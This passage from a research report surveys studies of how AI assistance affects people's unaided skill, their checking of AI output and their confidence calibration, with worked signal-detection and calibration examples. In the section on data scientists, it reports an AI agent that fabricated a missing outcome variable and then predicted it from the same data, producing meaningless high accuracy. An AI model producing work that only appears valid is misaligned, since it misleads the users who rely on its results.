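Liu and colleagues' participants had presumably learned fractions years earlier, and 15 minutes with an AI is unlikely to have erased that knowledge. More plausibly, the comparison group refreshed its memory by practising and the AI group didn't, or the AI group became less willing to try.

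With both a baseline and a comparison group, researchers can tell whether people failed to learn a skill or lost one they had. Invented average scores for new and experienced analysts illustrate this. For six months, half of the new analysts and half of the experienced ones worked with an AI, and the rest worked without one.

| | Baseline | After six months with AI | After six months without AI | Effect of AI |
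|---|---|---|---|---|
| New analysts | 20 | 25 | 50 | (25 − 20) − (50 − 20) = −25 |
| Experienced analysts | 80 | 70 | 79 | (70 − 80) − (79 − 80) = −9 |

The AI harmed the new analysts' competence more than the experienced analysts', even though none of the new analysts' averages fell. Without a comparison group, the company would have recorded a five-point gain. The experienced analysts did lose skill, but they can still do far more alone than the new ones.

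New analysts have to be taught a method they never learned, whereas experienced analysts may recover their skill after a few days of practice. The two groups' unaided self-efficacy may also be inaccurate for different reasons. An experienced analyst, for example, can remember years of success and may not notice that the skill has faded.

### Experienced doctors working without AI

The most discussed evidence that AI causes people to lose an established skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can highlight possible ones on the screen. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of experienced doctors at several medical centres. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of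 procedures. Afterwards, the figure for procedures they did without AI was 22.4%, about a fifth lower.

This result is valuable because it comes from trained doctors doing their normal work, where a missed adenoma can harm a patient. But the study was observational, and the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas. The rate could therefore have fallen even if the doctors were as skilled as before.

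The critics Margondai and colleagues cite also point out that the study covered only 19 doctors and didn't report how long they spent examining the bowel as they withdrew the camera. If the doctors hurried, their detection rate could have fallen without any loss of skill. Neither the number of adenomas found per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths declined significantly. One would expect both to fall if the doctors had become worse at recognising adenomas, although a study this small could miss a modest decline.

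An earlier randomised trial found that the same type of AI didn't improve detection. Margondai and colleagues think this complicates the idea that doctors came to depend on the AI. This objection is weaker than the others because people can rely on a tool that doesn't help them. A doctor who waits for the software to highlight a growth might search less carefully even if the software finds nothing extra.

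The evidence that automation can weaken some skills and spare others is better established in aviation. According to Margondai and colleagues, pilots who use automation largely keep their manual flying skills but become worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. An unaided test for experienced office workers should therefore cover judgement as well as routine steps. After a year with an assistant, Nadia might still write formulas quickly but take longer than she used to to notice that the costs on the second sheet are out of date.

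Experienced people can also gain from using AI. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which an AI drafting assistant improved the work that senior patent lawyers later did without it, but not the work of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to recognise which suggestions were worth learning from.

A hospital could test for loss of skill more convincingly by introducing AI to doctors in a random order over a year. Every doctor would still do some procedures without AI, on randomly assigned patients, and the hospital would record how long each examination took. If detection without AI fell among doctors who already had it but stayed the same among those still waiting, differences between patients could not easily explain the result.

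## Testing whether people can check AI work

The Turkish pupils and the Middlebury students took tests of whether they could do a task themselves. Someone who hands a whole task to an assistant needs a different competence, which is checking the result well enough to decide whether to accept it.

Nadia might be able to write every formula for ranking ten products by profit and still accept an assistant's faulty ranking, because a finished table looks tidy even when the costs behind it are wrong. Someone who can't write the formulas may still notice that the top-ranked product is implausible.

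Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, draw on an earlier classification of 19,265 work task descriptions that separates execution (producing a first version) from evaluation (judging whether that version is correct and fit for use). People who delegate do less execution but still have to evaluate the result. They also take on unfamiliar work, and if they couldn't have done it themselves, they can't check the result by redoing it. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, cite an OpenAI analysis in which 16.8% of ChatGPT use at work involved tasks outside the user's own occupation.

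### A test with planted errors

To test how well people check AI work, an evaluator can collect an assistant's outputs, have experts verify them, and then put known errors into some of them. People inspect each output without AI and either accept it or flag it as faulty. The test needs correct outputs too, because a person who flagged everything would catch every error.

For the shop's workbook, the evaluator might swap two products' costs in one ranking and count some sales twice in another. Gan and Gan recommend using cases that people haven't seen before, and note that the test covers only the kinds of error planted. Errors modelled on the assistant's real mistakes should therefore be more informative than arbitrary ones. The evaluator should also ask people where the error is, since someone may flag a faulty ranking for an unrelated reason.

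Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) ran a test of this kind in *EduPanel* with 12 people who had teaching experience. Participants first watched 12 teaching videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, and rated how far they agreed with each score. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. Participants knew the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had introduced errors.

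The analysis compared 26 planted errors with 80 scores that the researchers counted as correct. Given one planted error and one correct score chosen at random, the agreement ratings would identify the error about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure may be a little high because the researchers dropped planted errors on which the experts had no clear consensus, and because the person who decided the correct scores had read the participants' own ratings.

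### Telling skill from caution

A person can catch fewer errors for two quite different reasons. They may have become worse at seeing the difference between good and bad work, or they may need more evidence before they object. Signal detection theory separates the two. It uses the hit rate H, the share of faulty outputs that the person flags, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of sound outputs that they flag:

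d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.25) is −0.67. The theory assumes that every output seems wrong to the checker to some degree, that faulty outputs tend to seem more wrong than sound ones, and that the checker flags any output that exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the same measures to language models' decisions about when to act, describes the sensitivity d′ as the distance between the checker's impressions of faulty outputs and of sound ones, in units of their spread. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those two sets of impressions. A d′ of 0 means that the checker can't tell faulty outputs from sound ones. When c is positive, the checker leans toward accepting outputs rather than flagging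 them.

Suppose Nadia's colleague Tom checks 20 of the assistant's rankings before he starts using it and 20 new ones after a month of use. Each set has 8 faulty rankings.

| | Before AI use | After AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty rankings flagged | 6 of 8 (H = 0.75) | 4 of 8 (H = 0.50) |
| Sound rankings flagged | 3 of 12 (F = 0.25) | 1 of 12 (F = 0.08) |
| d′ | 0.67 + 0.67 ≈ 1.35 | 0 + 1.38 ≈ 1.38 |
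| c | 0 | 0.69 |
| Correct verdicts | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

Tom tells good AI work from bad about as well as before, but he has become more willing to accept whatever he is checking. He now catches a third fewer errors, though his number of correct verdicts hasn't changed. An evaluator who counted only the errors caught would wrongly conclude that he had lost a third of his checking competence.

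Whether that is a problem depends on how common and how serious the errors are. Suppose a missed error is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so a miss counts as 10 points and a false alarm as 1. On these tests, Tom's mistakes total 23 points before (2 misses and 3 false alarms) and 41 afterwards. But if only 5 in every 100 of the assistant's rankings were faulty, his old habits would lead to about 36 points per 100 rankings and his new ones to about 33. Accepting more can be a sensible response to an assistant that is usually right. Both tests should therefore have the same share of faulty outputs, because otherwise people may adjust their threshold to suit the test.

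Twenty outputs are too few to judge one person. Each of Tom's d′ values has a standard error between 0.6 and 0.7, and even his change in c is only about one and a half standard errors. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 faulty and 100 sound cases would reduce the standard error of d′ to about 0.25 in their example. Few employees will check 200 rankings, so an evaluator would normally average over many people.

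Short tests also produce rates of 0 or 1, for which z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, corrected only these extreme rates, by adding 0.5 to the number flagged and 1 to the number of cases. Correcting everyone's rates treats people more evenly, and would give Tom a d′ of 1.20 both times.

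*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) provides a before-and-after example of this method. Analysts learned to recognise AI-generated images from a set of 50 generated images and only 7 real ones, so they might have just learned to call everything AI. Their sensitivity (d′) rose by 0.36, while their response bias (c) changed by only −0.12, which could easily be chance. The training seems to have improved their skill, although spotting a generated image is a different task from finding an error in an AI's analysis.

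### A month of judging news with an AI

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake, discussed them with a GPT-4o chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. They then judged new items alone.

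The chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they were using it. But their accuracy on the new items afterwards was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the decline was on fake items, where accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks.

Rani and colleagues don't report d′, but the pattern differs from Tom's. If people had only become readier to accept news as real, they should also have mistaken fewer real items for fakes. In an invented example where people caught 75% of fakes at first and 50% later, but wrongly rejected 25% of real items both times, d′ would halve from 1.35 to 0.67 and c would rise from 0 to 0.34. On that reading, people became both worse at telling real news from fake and readier to accept news as real.

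The loss may have been temporary. When people judged items at the start of a session, before any AI help, they were 6.8 points less accurate in the last session than in the first, but the difference was not significant. They may have done worse at the end of a 40-minute session because they were tired or still relying on a chatbot that was no longer there. The study had no group working without AI, so boredom with judging news could also explain the loss. Participants also had little reason to practise doubting the AI, because the researchers had already removed the six items it got wrong.

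The researchers also looked at how the chatbot argued. People tended to be more accurate on fake items after it asked guiding questions, with a correlation of 0.29. That correlation was barely statistically significant, and the analysis covered up to 21 conversational strategies, so one such result could easily arise by chance.

Some participants believed they had improved. Eighteen of the 67 began sceptical of the AI and became more confident in it, and one of them said it had taught them to compare sources. Rani and colleagues contrast such reports with the fall in accuracy, but they give that fall for the whole sample, not for these 18.

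### A protocol for effects that last

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, notes that the news study had no comparison group, which limits what it can show about cause, and proposes a protocol with two comparison groups. Epistemic transfer is the effect of earlier AI-assisted checking on how well people later judge new claims without AI, compared with spending that time another way.

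Everyone first judges claims without AI. The evaluator then randomly assigns people to four kinds of practice. One group sees the AI's verdict straight away. A second sees the evidence and has to record a judgement before the verdict appears. A third practises without AI, and a fourth does something unrelated. Right after practice, people in the two AI groups judge new claims, with the AI available for a random selection of those claims. One to two weeks later, all four groups judge another set of claims without AI, and then learn the correct answers.

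The protocol yields two quantities:

Epistemic Transfer Effect = later accuracy after AI practice − later accuracy after the alternative

Tool-Removal Cost = accuracy with the AI − accuracy without it, just after practice

Trattner gives an invented example in which later accuracy is 70% after AI practice, 70% after practice without AI and 60% after no practice, and having the AI available adds 20 points. The transfer effect is then 0 compared with practising alone and +10 compared with not practising. Trattner calls the first result "verification on loan", because the AI's extra help disappears when the AI is removed. The second comparison shows that people still learned something. Researchers claiming the first result would have to show that later scores are practically equal after practice with and without AI, and a non-significant difference wouldn't be enough.

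A study of health claims shows how hard this is. It randomly assigned 552 American adults to see the evidence before the AI's answer, see the answer first, or practice with sources. About eight days later, 474 of them returned to judge 16 new claims. The evidence-first group did no better than the answer-first group and may have done slightly worse (odds ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.00). In the immediate test, accuracy was 19 to 28 points higher with the AI than without it. But the assisted claims always came first, so fatigue could explain part of the gap, and Trattner doesn't count it as a measured Tool-Removal Cost.

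The framework concerns public claims, and its assistant may be right every time, as it was in the health study. To test whether people can check AI work, an evaluator would replace the claims with AI outputs and make some of them faulty. Trattner recommends varying the correctness of the advice for this purpose. Reporting d′ and c alongside accuracy would also help, because accuracy alone would have missed the change in Tom.

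### How a better checking tool can reduce practice

Many organisations will have software do some of the checking as well. Gan and Gan model what then happens to "verification capacity", the ability of staff to detect a specified error when the automated checker is unavailable. In their model, evidence from independent sources adds up in units of d′ squared:

d′² with the checker = d′² of the person alone + d′² of the checker alone

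A reviewer with a d′ of 1.65 and a checker with a d′ of 2.5 should together reach √(1.65² + 2.5²), or about 3.0. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the reviewer alone catches 50% of errors and the pair catches 91%. Comparing the pair's actual d′ with the predicted value also tests for deference. If the pair reaches only 2.5, the reviewer is adding nothing, perhaps because they accept whatever the checker reports or because both miss the same errors.

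Extra skill helps less when the checker is good. Raising this reviewer's own d′² by 1 would increase the share of errors caught by about 11 percentage points without a checker, by just over 2 points with this one, and by about 0.1 with a checker whose d′ is 4. Practice takes time, so an organisation that weighs that time against the benefits will provide less practice as the checker improves. Gan and Gan simulated three such organisations.

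| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught with checker | Errors caught when it has just failed | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures depend on the chosen costs and rates of forgetting, so they illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The third organisation's approach is defensible, because over a long run that includes failures it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the first. It does worst at the start of a failure, when staff have had no recent practice.

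Retraining at that point comes too late for the first decisions. If skill fades by 10% per period and new training takes four periods to help, staff must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37 times, the skill they need. The organisation could also have staff flag more outputs, the reverse of Tom's shift. If they wrongly flagged 20% of sound outputs instead of 5%, the third organisation's initial detection rate would rise from 21.5% to 50.6%, with no gain in skill.

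The central assumption is that the tool and human skill can replace each other, but some tools make expertise more valuable, and Gan and Gan accept that good training could prevent the loss of skill. The real-world evidence is indirect, since neither the colonoscopy study nor the research on pilots separates lost practice from other possible causes. But some professions already require a minimum amount of recent practice. American airline pilots, for example, must have made three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days.

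Gan and Gan propose testing the mechanism with a staggered rollout, like the one suggested for the hospital, in which teams receive a checking tool in random order. Researchers would measure checking competence before the rollout, record how much each team relies on the tool and how much it still practises, and periodically test staff without the tool. A separate randomised training programme could show whether replacing the lost practice prevents skill from declining. If skill held steady despite less practice, the model's assumption about forgetting would probably be wrong for that task. The study would have to be large, because a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases couldn't detect the loss of skill that the model predicts over one period.

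### What professionals missed when they checked by hand

Ma and colleagues observed 20 data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers at a large technology company. Participants had 30 minutes to use an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. They were told in the instructions that the data didn't record who had left. Without intervention, the agent tended to make up that information from other columns and then predict it from the same columns, which produced high but meaningless accuracy.

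Of the 15 participants who ended up with a trained model, 11 had this flaw in their work, and none of the 11 noticed it. Two people had the agent review its own work and submitted everything the task required, but still missed the flaw. One designer read closely and also missed it, saying they "cannot really pick out issues" but would "keep reading".

Participants who trusted AI more before the session were more confident afterwards in the quality of their output (correlation 0.68). Their work was not significantly more complete or valid. The study was small enough that it could have missed a modest link between trust and quality, but participants' confidence was clearly a poor substitute for inspecting their work.

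Participants then closed the agent and spent 30 minutes on two tasks by hand. They improved a plan for a different analysis, about which employees were using an AI tool, and criticised a finished notebook of code and results. The researchers had planted eight defects in the notebook, five of which were also in the plan.

| Planted defect | Caught in either document (of 20) | Caught in the notebook (of 20) |
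|---|---|---|
| Excluded employees who didn't use the tool | 14 | 5 |
| Measured use in only one way | 12 | 8 |
| Compared departments but not job levels | 12 | 9 |
| Chose a poor chart for stakeholders | 8 | 4 |
| Treated a correlation above 0.3 as a conclusion | 5 | 2 |
| Scaled a chart so that tiny correlations looked large | 3 | 3 |
| Described steps that the code didn't carry out | 0 | 0 |
| Never stated that the correlations were near zero | 0 | 0 |

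Ma and colleagues conclude that people rarely catch defects that require comparing a claim with its evidence, such as the last three. The first column exaggerates the difference because people had two chances to catch the other five. In the notebook alone, two to nine people caught each of those five, while three caught the sixth and nobody caught the last two. This smaller difference still suggests that planted errors should include some that people can find only by opening the code or checking the numbers.

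The critique was open-ended, so someone may have noticed a defect but thought it too minor to mention. The results don't include a count of sound passages that people wrongly criticised, so d′ can't be calculated. The study also didn't examine whether confident participants caught more of the planted defects.

### Checking self-efficacy has not had this test

No study seems to have validated a self-efficacy scale for checking AI work by comparing people's scores with how well they find planted errors. Ma and colleagues surveyed people about their confidence in their data-science skills, in prompting an AI and in the agent's abilities, but not about their confidence in finding the agent's mistakes.

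The closest candidate is the questionnaire in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025). One of its studies compared people's scores on the scale with how accurately they judged a chatbot's answers. That task is much closer to checking AI work than the reasoning puzzles in an earlier study, where the researchers had found no association. But the scale measures whether people tend to verify and reflect when they use AI, which they may do even if they doubt that they would find an error.

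Research on broader self-ratings gives little reason to assume that a new scale would reflect people's actual ability. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) combined three studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI literacy with their scores on a test of it, and found an average correlation of 0.055, close to zero. All three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same questionnaire, and Verí excluded self-efficacy as a separate kind of belief. Items about particular errors in a particular workbook might match ability more closely.

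A validation study could have people rate the four checking items from the spreadsheet scale and then inspect rankings with matching difficulties and time limits. The ratings should predict d′, because ratings that predicted only the number of errors caught might just identify people who flag a lot.

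## Comparing what people believe with what they can do

An evaluator learns much more from a confidence rating if the person then attempts the task they rated. Bandura, Adams and Beyer made this comparison in 1977 with adults who had a snake phobia. After treatment, people judged whether they could do each of a series of increasingly frightening tasks with a snake, and then tried them. The researchers calculated how often people's judgements matched what they did on the same task.

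Comparing ratings with scores item by item reveals errors that totals hide. For example, someone who is sure of their formulas and doubtful about their charts could be bad at formulas and good at charts. Their average rating might still match their average score, even though they were wrong about both skills.

### Signed error, absolute error and sensitivity

Suppose an evaluator asks Nadia to rank products without AI, using five workbooks at each of the four difficulty levels in her unaided items. Her new colleague Greta does the same. They get the same number right at every level, but Nadia gave the ratings reported earlier, while Greta rated herself at 80 on every item.

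| Workbook | Correct (each) | Nadia's rating | Rating minus % correct | Greta's rating | Rating minus % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs listed with each sale | 5 of 5 | 90 | −10 | 80 | −20 |
| Costs on a second sheet | 4 of 5 | 60 | −20 | 80 | 0 |
| Varied spellings too | 1 of 5 | 40 | +20 | 80 | +60 |
| Duplicate sales too | 0 of 5 | 10 | +10 | 80 | +80 |
| **Average** | **50%** | **50** | **0** | **80** | **+30** |

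To follow the 1977 method, the evaluator could count a rating of 50 or more as "I can do this". Nadia's judgements then match the result for 18 of the 20 workbooks and Greta's for 10. But the match rate depends heavily on which tasks are in the test. On the two easier levels alone, both women's judgements would match 9 out of 10 results, and the test would miss Greta's errors on the harder levels.

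Signed error shows whether a person is overconfident or underconfident overall:

signed error = mean confidence − proportion correct.

It is 0 for Nadia and +30 for Greta. Nadia's zero is slightly flattering, because she underrates herself on easy workbooks and overrates herself on hard ones. Absolute error stops these from cancelling out. The evaluator sorts the attempts into groups, takes the gap between confidence and success in each group without its sign, and averages the gaps:

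absolute error = Σ (n_g / N) × |mean confidence_g − proportion correct_g|,

where n_g is the number of attempts in group g and N is the total. Grouping by difficulty gives (10 + 20 + 20 + 10) / 4 = 15 for Nadia and (20 + 0 + 60 + 80) / 4 = 40 for Greta.

Researchers often group attempts by reported confidence instead. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) used four ranges of equal width in *As Confidence Aligns* and called the result the expected calibration error. Nadia's error would still be 15, because her four ratings fall into different ranges. Greta's would drop to 30, because all her ratings fall into one range, so her mistakes about which workbooks are hard no longer count. Evaluators should therefore report how they grouped the attempts.

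Sensitivity is how well someone's confidence separates the tasks they get right from the tasks they get wrong. The usual measure is the area under a curve (AUC) that plots the share of correct answers above a confidence cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it, for every cut-off. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means confidence separates right from wrong answers no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

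Nadia got ten workbooks right and ten wrong, which makes 100 pairs of one correct and one incorrect workbook. She rated the correct one higher in 91 pairs and the same in 8. Ties count as half, so her AUC is (91 + 4) / 100 = 0.95. Greta's pairs are all ties, so her AUC is 0.5. If Greta lowered every rating by 30 points, her signed error would be zero, but she still couldn't tell her manager which workbooks to give to someone else.

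On Bandura's scale, 50 means "moderately certain can do", and a person who chooses it isn't necessarily predicting success half the time. This affects signed and absolute error but not AUC, which depends only on the order of the ratings. The evaluator can avoid the problem by asking "How many of five workbooks like this one would you rank correctly?"

Chance is the other difficulty. Someone who says 60 and succeeds 60% of the time will get exactly three out of five only about a third of the time. Luck alone will put their result about 17 points away from their rating on average, so Nadia's absolute error of 15 is no evidence that she misjudges herself. Averaging over many people reduces the effect of luck on signed error but not on absolute error, which is always somewhat too high when each group contains only a few attempts.

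### Overestimating a score achieved with AI

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) measured signed error and AUC among people using ChatGPT in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*. The journal version has the better-known title *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*. In the first study, 246 people answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. They had to consult GPT-4o at least once per question and rate their confidence in each answer. At the end, they estimated how many they had got right "using the AI".

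The second study had 452 people, 207 of whom worked without AI. The researchers also promised extra pay for accurate estimates, in case people in the first study hadn't bothered to think about theirs.

| Group | Estimated score (of 20) | Actual score | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with AI | 16.50 | 12.98 | +3.52 |
| Study 2, with AI | 17.13 | 13.31 | +3.82 |
| Study 2, without AI | 13.62 | 9.71 | +3.91 |

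People with AI scored between three and four points higher than people without it, and overestimated their scores by nearly four points. (In the first study, the people without AI were 3,543 people who had taken the same test in earlier research.) The bottom row of the table shows that people without AI overestimated their scores just as much, so AI raised both the scores and the estimates without changing the gap between them. Aalto University, where several of the researchers work, announced the results under the headline *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, which these figures don't support.

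The first study suggested that AI makes overestimation worse, but its comparison group came from a different project. The second study is better evidence because both of its groups were recruited for it.

The same problem affects a broader theory. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026) argues that AI separates output, understanding and self-assessment, because people judge themselves by the polished output. Koch presents these experiments as the central evidence and says the gap between estimated and actual scores widens with AI, but it didn't widen in the second study. The separation Koch describes may well happen in some settings.

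All these estimates concern assisted performance, so they are close to with-AI self-efficacy. The errors in them may also have come mainly from misjudging the AI. After the first study, people guessed that ChatGPT would have got 17.7 questions right by itself, but it averaged 13.65. Someone who believes that guess and copies ChatGPT's answers will expect about 17 points without overrating their own reasoning. A current model would probably answer nearly all these questions correctly, so the same estimate of 17 might then be too low.

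People's estimates of how many questions they would get right without AI hardly changed, from 11.64 before the session to 11.61 afterwards. In the internet-search experiments, by contrast, people's opinion of their own knowledge rose. Nobody in the first study took the test without AI, so it is unknown whether these estimates were accurate.

Sensitivity was poor with or without AI (0.62 and 0.61, respectively, in the second study). When a person got one answer right and another wrong, they had been more confident in the right one only slightly more often than chance. People who double-check only the answers they feel unsure about may therefore miss errors.

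### Predicting a test without AI

Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, asked people how well they expected to perform without AI, which matters more for unaided competence. In August 2026, 704 people in the UK practised ten fraction problems. Most had an AI assistant, and everyone saw the correct solution after each problem. They then predicted how many of six new problems they would solve without AI, and took that test.

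| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Unaided test | Predicted minus actual score (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% | −0.93 |
| AI only | 18% | 62% | −0.53 |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% | −0.60 |
| AI with reward | 15% | 58% | −0.68 |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% | −0.55 |

Every group underestimated itself by 9 to 16 percentage points. The differences between groups were not significant (p = 0.219), nor were the differences in AUC. People who had practised with AI were slightly less pessimistic than those who hadn't. That could be a small real effect, but this experiment can't establish that it is.

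People in Maier's AI-only group had solved 77% of the practice problems but expected to solve only about 53% of the test problems. They evidently distinguished what they had done with the assistant from what they could do alone. Bastani's pupils, by contrast, hadn't noticed that they had learned less. Maier's participants knew from the start that the test would be unaided, and the worked solutions may have reminded them which problems they couldn't do.

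In the two projects, people overestimated themselves on the law school questions and underestimated themselves on the fractions, whether or not they used AI. The direction of the error therefore seems to depend more on the task and the question than on the AI. An evaluator who tested only AI users could have wrongly attributed either error to the assistant.

### Telling people how they have used the assistant

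Maier and colleagues ran their experiment mainly to see whether people would hand over less of the work if the assistant stayed fully available. By default, the assistant explained how to approach a problem, and it gave the complete answer only if someone explicitly asked. A second language model classified what each person requested on each problem as no help, guidance, an intermediate result or the full answer.

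After each problem, people in the feedback groups read a short message that a language model wrote from their own record. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding on the next problems. A chart placed the problem on a line from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The message never told people how much help to request.

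In the reward groups, a correct answer earned ten points if the person had used no AI or had received only guidance from it, five if the AI had given an intermediate result, and one if it had given the full answer. The points had no cash value.

Feedback cut the odds of asking for a full answer by about half (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.00) and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half (odds ratio 1.51, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 2.33). With feedback, the share of practice problems on which people asked for the answer was about five percentage points lower, and test scores were five or six points higher. The reward had no significant effect on either outcome, and people who received it scored, if anything, lower on the test.

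The evidence for feedback is encouraging but not strong. Both results count as significant because the researchers had specified the direction in advance and used one-sided tests. Both would narrowly miss significance with the more usual two-sided tests. Feedback also brought people only to about the level of the group that practised without AI.

What people asked for helps explain the difference between feedback and reward. About 38% of the feedback group asked for at least one full answer, almost the same as the 39% in the AI-only group. But after asking once, people with feedback asked again on the next problem 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without it. The reward mostly made people avoid the assistant altogether, even for guidance that might have taught them something.

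Having access to the assistant didn't significantly lower test scores, though it did in Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments. One likely reason is that people had to ask for the answer, and most never did. The more often people asked, the worse they did on the test, but they may have been weaker at fractions from the start.

The feedback messages concerned people's behaviour, and they changed that behaviour without a detectable change in how well people predicted their scores. The calibration results therefore don't show that feedback worked by giving people a more accurate view of their ability. An evaluator who measured success only by calibration would have missed the benefit.

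### Confidence that drifts toward the AI's

Many AI systems display how confident they are, which can affect how confident users feel about their own work. In Li and colleagues' experiment, 270 people judged strangers' incomes, as in Spitzer and Holstein's study. They did 40 cases alone, 40 with an AI, and 40 more alone. For each case, they gave an answer and their confidence in it. In the middle stage, after answering, they also saw the AI's answer and its confidence, which averaged 80.4%.

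People's confidence moved closer to the AI's in the middle stage and stayed partly there in the last stage, after the AI was removed. Their accuracy didn't change, and averaged about 64% without help. The shift was in the wrong direction for most people, because 201 of the 270 were overconfident in the middle stage but less confident than the AI. For someone with 64% accuracy, moving from 72% to 76% confidence would raise the signed error from 8 points to 12.

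The shift could also help. The 25 overconfident people who were more confident than the AI became better calibrated as their confidence fell toward the AI's. The 44 who underrated themselves became better calibrated as their confidence rose, until it exceeded their actual accuracy.

Confidence also became a worse indicator of which people were more accurate. In the first stage, more confident people were slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.17. By the last stage, the correlation was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

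Some participants saw after every case whether they had been right. Their confidence moved less, and by the last stage it was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the beginning. Regular feedback on correctness is therefore a plausible remedy, but office work often doesn't provide it.

The experiment's weakness is that everyone saw the same confident AI. People might have grown more confident over 120 cases anyway, and for most of them that would have looked like moving toward 80%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that most participants could move in only one direction. Showing half of them an AI with an average confidence of 60% would test the explanation properly. The system was also a simple classifier that displayed a percentage, and a chatbot's confident prose may affect people differently.

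### Confident answers from wrong advice

The largest gap between confidence and accuracy comes from experiments that deliberately used questions the AI model nearly always got wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five such experiments with 3,132 people. Participants saw six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them.

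In one of the early experiments, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time. When they could consult the AI, this fell to 3%. A later experiment, with 812 people, also measured confidence from 0 to 100:

| | Correct | Confidence | Approximate signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 28% | 29.6 | +2 |
| AI, no money at stake | 10% | 75.9 | +66 |
| No AI, money at stake | 33% | 37.7 | +5 |
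| AI, money at stake | 17% | 73.5 | +57 |

When people earned ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten for each wrong one, they consulted the AI a little less and got more answers right, but remained almost as confident. In the last experiment, the AI's advice appeared automatically, and people still almost never declined to answer.

The researchers designed the questions to produce the fall in accuracy, so it isn't evidence about AI in general. Newer models often answered most of the questions correctly, though every model tested failed on the hardest. The unjustified rise of about 40 points in people's confidence is the result that should generalize. People rated their confidence in particular answers they got with AI, and nobody rated what they could do alone. The rise is a reason to be suspicious of high with-AI ratings until someone has checked the output.

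People without AI declined to answer only 17% of the time in the experiment that asked for confidence ratings, compared with 32% to 44% in similar groups that weren't asked for them. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that asking for the ratings encouraged people to guess. An evaluator who wants to know when people admit ignorance might collect ratings from only half of the participants.

### Feeling competent and becoming more skilled

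A design can also make people feel more competent without teaching them measurably more. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) had 628 people choose exercises for fictional characters. For example, the AI suggested pilates for Natalie, a retired 62-year-old woman who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible.

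Some participants read a one-sided explanation, which listed everything in favour of pilates. Others read a contrastive explanation, which stated that many people would choose resistance training and then covered only why pilates would do more for Natalie's flexibility. To write the contrastive explanations, the system needed a separate model to predict which exercise people would probably choose.

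People who read these contrastive explanations improved their unaided decisions significantly more than people who read one-sided ones, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. The contrastive explanations probably helped because they addressed the mistake each reader was about to make.

In another version, people chose first, and the AI then contrasted its suggestion with their actual choice. The two contrastive versions didn't differ significantly in how much people learned, but people felt more competent when the explanation came before their decision. Perhaps people find it more pleasant to read about a mistake that "many people" make than to have an AI correct their own.

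A company that chose between the two versions by asking users how competent they felt would pick the first. That would be reasonable, since people may keep using a tool they like, but it wouldn't be evidence that the first version teaches more. The study covered only short-term learning, and perceived competence is broader than self-efficacy for choosing the right exercise.

### What a rise or a fall can mean

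Interpreting a change in unaided self-efficacy requires knowing the change in unaided test scores too. The examples below are invented, and the first and third describe Ines and Paul, the database users from the beginning.

| Unaided self-efficacy | Unaided test | Signed error | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 → 60 | 40 → 60 | 0 → 0 | The person has learned something and knows it |
| 30 → 50 | 50 → 50 | −20 → 0 | The person has stopped underrating themselves |
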